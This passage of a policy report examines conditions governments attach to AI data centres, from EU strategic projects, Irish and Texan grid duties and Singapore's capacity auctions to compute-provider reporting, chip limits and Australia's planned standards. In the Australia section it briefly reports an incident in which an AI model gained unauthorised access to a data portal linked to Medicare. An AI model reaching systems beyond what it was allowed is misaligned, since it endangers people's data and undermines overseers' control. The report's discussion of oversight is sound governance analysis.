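- A member state that sets sustainability requirements must use the EU's standard indicators, which cover matters such as energy and water use.
- States must allocate land, power and other resources in the zone on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and must prevent speculators from reserving them.

Neither condition concerns security, recovery from failures or access for public services. NIS2 would still apply to most commercial operators, but data centres in a zone would get faster permits without doing more than the law requires. The second condition might also make it harder for governments to ask for more. If a government reserved the zone's scarce power for sites under European control, an American cloud company would probably complain that the terms discriminated against it.

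There are good reasons to keep the list of conditions for zones short, though a requirement to demonstrate a recovery time would add only one item. A builder can plan around a fixed rule, while a negotiated list of promises takes months and favours companies with good lobbyists. The Commission also wants capacity in regions that have little, and extra conditions there could drive investment back to Frankfurt or Dublin.

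### Strategic projects in the EU

Article 14 would let the Commission select individual projects through open calls. A strategic project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

- (a) It directly supports essential public functions such as healthcare, research or public safety.
- (b) It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- (c) It contributes to the security and stability of the electricity grid.
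- (d) It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- (e) It relieves a major local shortage of compute and contributes significantly to the local economy.

Criteria (a), (c) and (d) each address some form of resilience, but a project could qualify on (b) and (e) alone. For example, a company might build a data centre with an experimental cooling system in a region the Commission had listed as short of compute. It could then rent the whole building to one foreign developer without promising anything about security, public access or the grid.

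Nine of the ten possible pairs of criteria include at least one of (a), (c) and (d). But none of the five criteria requires protection against intruders, theft of model weights or orders from a foreign government, so even a project that served hospitals and supported the grid could qualify without committing to any such protection. The proposal's assurance levels also would not cover a strategic data centre that sold only to private customers.

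Strategic status could be worth a lot. The European Commission wants strategic projects to receive support from EU programmes, and member states could add their own within state aid rules. Some projects would also get a "competitiveness seal", a mark of quality under the EU's planned competitiveness fund. The fund's own conditions might exclude a project with weak security, but a builder would not have to address security to gain strategic status.

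The rules on losing strategic project status are stronger than anything in the British Covenant. The Commission could withdraw the status from a project that no longer met the criteria or whose application had contained incorrect information that affected the decision. The project would then lose all the rights that the status carries under the Act. The status would otherwise last for the project's predicted lifetime, so in principle the Commission could still withdraw it long after construction.

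In practice, the threat of losing the status would weaken once a data centre opened, because the centre would already have used its permits and the proposal does not provide for recovering grants when the Commission withdraws the status. Article 14 also requires no regular reports, so the Commission might not learn that a project had dropped its public users. The shortage criterion is strange to apply over time, because a successful project helps to end the shortage that qualified it. Since the Commission "may" withdraw the status but does not have to, it could sensibly let such a project keep it, but it could also do so for a project that had broken its commitments.

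Parliament and the Council could fix most of this with two amendments. One would require every strategic project to demonstrate a given level of security, in addition to meeting the two criteria. The other would require a yearly report to a body that did not choose the project.

### Two American orders

The United States briefly offered companies a deal with much stricter conditions. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on federal land for frontier AI data centres. Private companies would compete to lease the sites and pay the full cost of building. The government would speed up permits, aiming for construction to start by the beginning of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027.

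The winners would have had to bring enough new clean power to match their electricity use. They would also have had to protect the sites against cyber attacks, physical intrusion and tampering with supplies, and help evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. Few other schemes have tied faster access to a site so directly to the safety of what a company does there. A lease is a good way to enforce such terms because the government remains the landlord for decades.

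President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, before companies had shown whether they would accept its commitments. He replaced it with his own order but kept the idea of using federal land. The Energy Department had already listed 16 possible sites by April, and on 24 July it named four sites to take forward, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

The July order selects projects mainly by size. A data centre project needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, and a sponsor can qualify by committing at least $500 million. At $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.3 costs:

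(100 MW ÷ 1.3) × $38 million = $2.9 billion

Any AI site large enough to count would therefore spend almost six times the minimum the order requires. Qualifying projects can get financial support and faster environmental reviews. The order also presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a full review. It favours power plants that can run at any time, including gas, coal and nuclear, and has no equivalent of Biden's rule on new clean power.

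The security conditions were also dropped. An executive order directs agencies, so a builder is bound only by its lease and ordinary law. The Energy Department could still write strong protection for model weights into a lease, but the July order does not require it to. When the Defense Department leases land on a base, it must consider security, though mainly that of the base.

The difference between the orders has limited effect, because most American data centres stand on private land, where neither order's lease conditions would have applied. Their owners deal with state governments and local utilities, which now set some of the strictest resilience rules.

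### Duties in Ireland and Texas

Instead of bargaining for every commitment, a government can require all large data centres to support the grid as a condition of connecting. Ireland did this after a shortage of grid capacity around Dublin, and Texas did it after a winter storm.

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set its terms for connecting new data centres to the grid in December 2025. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the power it asks to draw from the grid. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so that it helps to supply other customers instead of sitting idle until a power cut. After a transition period of about six years, the data centre must also match 80% of its yearly electricity use with new renewable generation in Ireland.

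These are expensive duties. A 100 MW site running at 70% of capacity uses 70 MW on average, and 80% of that is 56 MW. An Irish onshore wind farm produces perhaps 28% of its maximum output over a year, so the owner would have to support about:

56 MW ÷ 0.28 = 200 MW of new wind farms

The data centre would need about another 100 MW of generators or batteries to meet the first duty. In return, it would get a clear route to a connection, after years in which the grid operator accepted almost no new data centres near Dublin.

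It is too early to see the effect on construction, but earlier experience shows how a rule for one network can overload another. When developers could not connect to the grid around Dublin, some built "islanded" sites that ran on gas. Alexander reports that Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, is concerned that the gas network may no longer cope. The regulator has consulted on a discount for data centres that let the gas company interrupt their supply. Murphy expects them to burn diesel during interruptions, which would protect the gas network but increase emissions. The duty to provide generation could add to the pressure on the gas network if most developers choose gas over batteries.

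Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. Four years earlier, a winter storm had forced the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to cut up to 20 GW of demand, and millions of people lost power. The law generally covers sites that draw 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their load or disconnect them when ERCOT orders power cuts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it.

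The rule gives a data centre another reason to buy good backup, since a site without it may lose power first. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the utility tests the equipment before connecting the site and ERCOT can see within seconds whether demand has fallen. Neither has to ask a minister whether a breach is serious enough to justify losing a valuable investment.

Senate Bill 6 also tries to shorten the queue. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Requests from large users nevertheless rose from about 63 GW at the end of 2024 to more than 220 GW a year later, though regulators were still writing the detailed rules for much of that time. That minimum fee is also small for a site worth billions. Ofgem's lowest proposed fee for a 100 MW site is more than 200 times as large, although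 a British developer would get it back.

Duties of this kind suit outcomes that every site should deliver and that an instrument can measure. They do less to protect computing services. ERCOT can stop a data centre from causing a blackout, but it has no reason to consider whether the machines inside serve a hospital or whether someone is copying a model from them. The law also protects the grid partly by shifting risk to the data centre's own customers, who depend on the backup working.

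### Singapore's calls for capacity

Singapore makes builders compete on their commitments. The island has little land and few sources of renewable energy, and by 2020 data centres used about 7% of its electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. In July 2022 it invited companies to bid for a limited amount of new capacity and judged the bids on energy efficiency, international connections and benefits to the economy.

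The pilot offered 60 MW. A year later Singapore's government awarded about 80 MW to four bidders: Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. A second call opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer and stricter terms. New sites must reach a PUE of 1.25 or better at full load and get at least half their power from approved green sources. By comparison, the target for new designs under Britain's Covenant is a PUE of 1.3.

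A competition can draw larger commitments from builders than a checklist. Under the Covenant, a builder has no reason to do more than the minimum on each test. A bidder in Singapore doesn't know what its rivals will offer, so it has to promise as much as it can afford. Officials also learn what each commitment costs, which is hard to find out by asking companies. But bidders may promise too much and then seek easier terms once the government depends on their sites.

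The results are good on efficiency but small in scale. Together, the two calls offer about 280 MW, a fifth of the roughly 1,400 MW that Singapore already had. Progress has also been slow. Equinix planned to open its 20 MW site only in early 2027, more than three years after winning. Much of the demand Singapore could not meet went to new data centres across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Singaporean companies can use that capacity with hardly any delay, but Malaysia controls the land and electricity. A country that rations capacity to get better terms may therefore become more dependent on its neighbours.

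Singapore's parliament set basic security requirements in October's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which leaves the government free to use the competitions to bargain over green power and investment. The bill also lets the regulator enforce economic promises, so the government keeps some power over a winning bidder after the site has opened. Britain's pending cyber security bill could set similar minimum requirements, but ministers would still need a separate way to enforce the Covenant's promises on public access, jobs and local benefits.

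## Conditions on who uses the compute and how AI is overseen

Most of the conditions described so far apply to a data centre's building, power supply or owner. Governments can also set conditions on who may rent the machines, whose work comes first, and what the operator must do when a customer breaks the rules. Such conditions could help governments oversee AI as well as supply it, because a company that wants to train a leading model needs a very large data centre and often needs a government's help to get one.

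Sastry and colleagues group these measures by what they let a government do. Visibility is the ability to track and assess how companies develop and use advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to make developers follow rules. The paper describes four possible mechanisms under each heading, though its authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

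| Capacity | Possible condition on a supported data centre | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Check large customers' identities and report the biggest training runs | The US proposed such rules in 2024 but had not finished them when its policy changed; the EU and California put reporting duties on developers |
| Allocation | Reserve computing time for researchers, startups or public services | Several countries share public or subsidised machines; reserved time at private sites is mostly a promise |
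| Enforcement | Suspend customers who break safety rules | Cloud companies enforce their own terms; a legal duty to enforce AI safety rules is a proposal |
| Enforcement | Use chips with built-in limits | The US tried a crude version in its export rules and abandoned it after a year |

### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. It defines a compute provider as any company that owns and operates the data centres, even one like Meta that mainly supplies itself. Each provider would have four roles. As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it would record how much compute each customer used. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and some facts about what they run. As an enforcer, it would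 restrict or refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

Governments already use other private companies as go-betweens. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and banks keep records and block illicit payments. Without a go-between, regulators depend largely on what AI developers choose to report about themselves.

A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's code. Its bills show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for 90 days. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the most the customer could have done is:

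10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

From the customer's bill alone, the provider can therefore rule out a 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, but not an 8-bit run, since the chips are twice as fast in that format. To settle the question, the provider would need basic technical data on how the customer used the hardware. Providers can already get such data, and Heim and colleagues think it would probably also let them tell large-scale training from inference.

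Bills are less useful if a developer splits a training run between two providers, because each provider sees only its own part. Money launderers split deposits to hide the total in the same way. A regulator could add the two parts of the run together only if both providers had verified the customer's identity and reported it in the same form.

A compute provider can't currently confirm what data a developer trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. "Confidential computing", which protects data while a chip processes it, might one day let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues say this needs more research.

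Oversight is also harder because many leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. When Google trains a model on its own machines, it is both provider and customer, and is unlikely to be eager to report itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house compute, but a regulator would then need its own inspectors. A government that has helped pay for a site, or leased the land, is well placed to write the inspectors' access into the contract.

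### The American reporting rule

The United States came closest to building this system. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. In September it proposed that companies in the United States report every quarter whether they had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters above a set speed would also have had to report.

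The department would then have sent the company questions about its training, its protection of model weights and its safety test results. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

In early 2024 the Biden administration briefly used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the Commerce Department. The reports were confidential, so there is no public evidence of whether they changed any decision. Critics objected that Congress had not written the law to regulate software.

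Since then, other governments have put similar duties on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations and intends to sell it in the EU. A California law of September 2025 requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Neither law depends on where the developer's chips are, so a company can't avoid them by renting a data centre abroad. But both rely on developers to report truthfully, and regulators could check those reports if they had records from compute providers.

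A reporting duty in a lease or grant agreement would be harder to undo than the American rule, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day but a contract changes only if both sides agree. Intel, for example, had to sign a new agreement when the government swapped its grant for shares.

The cost of reporting would be small for the companies it is meant to reach. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

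10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 seconds) = 69 million GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million of computing time. Even $100,000 of identity checks and paperwork would add less than 0.1%. The cost would matter much more if the threshold were low enough to include university laboratories, which is why Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI computing.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A list of who is training what, and when, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and a government might misuse it. Such records also create a sovereignty problem, because American authorities could demand the detailed records an American provider kept on a British ministry's computing. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American companies could find it harder to sell to foreign public bodies as a result. Keeping only totals, and only for very large customers, would reduce these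 risks but not remove them.

### How governments share out public compute

Governments have much more experience with allocation than with visibility, because they have long had to decide who gets time on their supercomputers. DSIT admitted in its 2025 roadmap that Britain had allocated this time slowly and had focused more on keeping machines busy than on what they produced. Its new policy for the AI Research Resource is "inclusivity, but not equality", which means that anyone may apply but ambitious projects with credible plans get priority.

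A general track gives companies, academics and public bodies short allocations on the machines through a simple application. A second track awards longer allocations through themed competitions in fields such as fusion, medicine and new materials. The remaining compute goes to the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which distribute their own shares as they see fit. DSIT set no percentage for either share.

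The institute's share supports oversight directly, because the institute needs computing time to test advanced models and attack their safeguards. It would be in a weak position if it had to borrow machines from the companies it examined. The Sovereign AI Unit's share is harder to judge. The unit can support British companies with both money and computing time, and its officials would find it awkward to stop supplying a company whose success their own reputations depended on.

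DSIT also reserved the right to redirect the machines in an emergency, such as a public health threat. This is the nearest thing Britain has to a compute reserve. The government can already direct how these machines are used, which it can't do for private sites under the Data Centre Covenant.

The EU offers startups and small companies free time on its AI Factories, which are public supercomputers with support staff. Applicants choose between a trial of up to 5,000 GPU-hours, a quick route for up to 50,000, and a slower one for larger projects. India subsidises time on private machines instead. By late 2025 its users paid about ₹65 (roughly $0.75) for a GPU-hour. If that price reflects the full 40% subsidy, the government pays about ₹43, and keeping all 38,000 GPUs busy for a year would cost it:

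38,000 × 8,760 hours × ₹43 = ₹14 billion

That is affordable within a five-year budget of ₹104 billion that also has to pay for other things, though not by a wide margin.

India has also been willing to commit large amounts of compute to a single company. It gave the startup Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, 360 times the limit of the EU's quick route. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of a recent frontier training run. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion weights. Few public compute programmes have produced as clear a result. The allocation also meant that Sarvam received most of the early subsidy.

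In the United States, a federal task force asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years to build a National AI Research Resource. The pilot that began a year later relied on existing public machines and company donations, including $30 million of services from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. By late 2025 it had supported more than 600 projects and 6,000 students. These counts show demand for the computing time, but they do not measure what the projects achieved or how many would have found machines elsewhere.

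The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in its 2024 survey of public compute programmes that industry can capture them, so that public money may end up strengthening the large companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. The institute saw conditions on access as one way to keep the benefits public. In the American pilot, capture can happen without anyone intending it, because a student who learns on donated Microsoft credits is likely to build later projects for the same cloud. British public machines avoid that problem but still run on Nvidia's chips and software.

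A government could require users to publish their model's weights or share their research data. Such terms suit a university, but a startup that must give away its product will have trouble raising money. The government could reasonably ask startups for something else, such as a discount for public services, and keep the publication rule for users who get their computing time free.

### Reserving time at private sites

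Public machines will supply only a small part of most countries' compute, so several governments want private data centres to share their capacity. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, said new data centres must be a "net-positive" for researchers, charities and startups, with "real access to compute power". He cited a memorandum in which Anthropic committed to this.

"Real access" could mean almost anything. Suppose a government asked a 100 MW site to give away 5% of its computing time. With a PUE of 1.3, the site has 77 MW of computing equipment, and 5% of that runs about 1,800 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. If they would otherwise rent for $3 an hour, the gift is worth:

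1,800 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $47 million a year

A free 5% reserve would cost the builder about £35 million a year. By the earlier estimate, a year's delay costs the owner of a finished but empty 100 MW building about £76 million, so the reserve would cancel the saving from connecting a year sooner in a little over two years. A permanent free reserve of 5% is therefore a high price for a connection one year earlier, though a builder might accept 1%, or 5% offered at a discount.

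Giving away idle time would be much cheaper, because the site would lose little more than the electricity. This would suit researchers, who can often wait until a weekend or pause a job when a paying customer arrives. Hospitals can't wait, so they need a guaranteed right to displace other customers in an emergency. Applying the same condition to both groups would either spend more than necessary on researchers or leave hospitals without compute when they need it.

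### Responding to violations

Enforcement through a data centre usually means ending a customer's access to computing services. Cloud companies already do this under their own terms of service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. This supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn much from information it already has. But Microsoft acted only after journalists reported the problem, so the case is poor evidence that providers will detect violations on their own.

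Heim and colleagues would let governments use this power, for example by having providers refuse customers who lack a required licence. Such a rule would need a licensing system for AI developers and an appeals process, because a mistaken suspension could ruin a small company within weeks. Sastry and colleagues want controls to come with legal safeguards and to apply only where a risk is serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

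Cutting off a developer can harm people who did nothing wrong, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A government that wants both enforcement and resilience could stop a developer's training while leaving its existing services running. Operators could usually do this, since training and inference often use separate groups of machines. Stopping training would not help if the danger came from the model already in service.

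Limits built into the chips themselves would not depend on the operator's cooperation. Sastry and colleagues suggest restricting how fast chips can exchange data, so that they work well in small groups but badly in the large clusters that training needs. The United States tried something similar in October 2022 by banning sales to China of powerful chips that also had very fast links. Nvidia responded with versions with slower links, and Chinese developers still trained strong models on them. A year later the United States dropped the test of link speed and banned those chips too.

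Other ideas in the list include chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and training runs that start only when several parties approve. Remote control is technically plausible, but foreign buyers dislike it. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that a kill switch would help hackers. In December it was reported to have built location-tracking software that customers could choose to install. For a country like Britain, using chips that Washington could disable would considerably increase the danger of a foreign cut-off.

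### Faster permits for better-guarded models

Developers have more reason to want security than any other part of Heim and colleagues' plan, since they can lose their lead if their model weights are stolen. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank where Fist also works, proposed "special compute zones." The federal government would speed up permits and power for very large AI clusters in chosen areas, and in return the builders would accept strict protection for model weights. President Biden's short-lived order on federal sites offered a similar exchange.

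A good reason to settle security when a builder applies for a permit is that guarded entrances, separate networks and strict limits on outgoing traffic are much cheaper to design into a building than to add later. An inspector can also check many of them before the site opens, while the government can still withhold approval. Staff vetting and daily discipline, however, can lapse at any time and often depend on the tenant rather than the landlord, so a zone would need contracts with both.

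The government may also be able to offer developers help with security, which they might value even if their permits were already on the way. When RAND set out its five security levels in 2024, it thought that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest. Those agencies could supply intelligence about attackers and people trained to imitate them.

The US government has tried a related exchange abroad. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a status for trusted foreign data centres, which could then import American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to let American officials review their security arrangements and customer lists. At home, the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for new security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. Those standards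 would not cover the commercial models that thieves are most likely to want.

Special compute zones are still a proposal. The main objection is that leading American developers can already build quickly on private land in states such as Texas. If a zone saves them only a few months, they will accept only modest security terms. Offering faster construction in return for security terms should work better in Britain or Ireland, where grid connections are scarcer, but those countries have fewer frontier models to protect.

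### Australia's two sets of conditions

Australia is trying to regulate both data centres and AI in one law. In March 2026, its government published expectations for data centre developers. In *AI data centres in Australia*, the law firm Mallesons complained that these were "framed as demands" and said the government should state what it would do to remove barriers, especially to grid connections. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the expectations would become binding standards. Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* describes the arrangement as quicker approvals in return for mandatory conditions.

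PM&C published its consultation paper in September. It separates requirements for all large data centres from added conditions for sites that train AI. By the account in International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the draft requirements would apply to commercial data centres of 30 MW or more. They cover five subjects:

- Energy: operators must pay for enough new renewable generation to match their demand, backed by batteries, pumped hydro or gas, and must reduce their load when the grid is under strain.
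- Water: they must use as little as possible.
- Costs: they must pay for their own grid connections and any extra water infrastructure, so that households don't.
- Communities: they must consult local people and councils.
- Skills: they must help to train workers.

The July announcement also promised controls on location, so that data centres would not compete with new housing, according to the law firm Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. Gadens explains that large sites would have to be "net-generators", putting at least as much power into the grid as they take out. A 30 MW site that runs at 70% of capacity uses 21 MW on average. A solar farm in Australia produces perhaps a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so the operator would need:

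21 MW ÷ 0.25 = 84 MW of solar panels

If officials check the balance only once a year, the site could meet the requirement and still draw all its power from coal and gas at night. The duty to cut load during shortages would protect the grid better.

When federal, state and territory leaders endorsed the standards in August, Clayton Utz could not yet tell what the conditions for AI training would involve. The consultation paper gives these conditions three aims: to benefit Australia's security and safety, to build local skills and research, and to support writers, artists and journalists. International Business Times reports that companies training large models would have to meet minimum safety and security rules and report certain AI incidents to the federal government.

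A threshold in megawatts would not be enough to identify those companies. With a PUE of 1.3, a site just under 30 MW could hold about 11,000 GB200 GPUs. Each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% of peak speed a run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (11,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 9.1 million seconds, or 105 days

A company could train a very large model in three and a half months without reaching the data centre threshold. The training conditions therefore need their own threshold, preferably measured in computing operations.

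The public had three weeks to respond, from 18 September to 9 October. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) listed six topics for comment, including energy, water and the thresholds. None covered AI safety, the protection of model weights or access to computing time, even though the training conditions would be the most unusual part of the law.

### From the data centre to the developer

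The government changed its approach to safety a month after the consultation closed. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose large penalties.

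The announcement followed a review of an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and another to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

Conditions on Australian data centres would not have covered that incident unless the model had been trained or run in one. This is the main weakness of overseeing AI through data centres. A model can affect a country without running on chips there, and a company that dislikes the local conditions can train elsewhere and still sell there. A duty on everyone who operates in the Australian market would cover such companies, although they could withdraw from a market that small if they found the terms too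 onerous. The risk is lower if Australia's rules resemble the EU's, because few companies can afford to leave the EU market.

Data centre conditions are still useful, because only a site in the country can offer local inspections, physical protection and reserved machines. Some Australian analysts want the conditions to cover access to models as well. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends using the standards to make American companies guarantee Australians access to their models in return for permission to build. Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* would attach such terms to foreign investment approvals, along with reserved computing capacity in case Australia ever has to train its own models.

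A guarantee of access protects against a company that prefers richer customers, but not against an American order like the one in June 2026. Reserved machines with a stored model would be more useful against such an order.

All of these plans assume that companies want to train AI in Australia, but copyright law may discourage them. In July the government said it would not create a copyright exception letting developers train on creative works without permission. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* argues that developers could afford Australian licences but fear that paying for them would concede that a market for training data exists. That could weaken their claim in American courts that training is "fair use" and needs no licence. In September Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government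 was considering allowing training on local content after all. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the country's cyber chief was urging Anthropic and OpenAI to train in Australia. The government will find it hard to insist on strict conditions while it is so eager for investment.

How much influence a host country would gain is uncertain. Janet Egan, who co-authored both Sastry and colleagues' paper and Heim and colleagues', argued in an August discussion with Walker (2026), *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, that training gives a host more leverage than inference. A developer can move inference between sites fairly easily, but few places can hold a large training run, and moving one partway through would waste months. But the leverage may not last, because the developer can copy a finished model out of the country in minutes. Australia would then have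 influence over the developer's next model only if the developer still needed the site.
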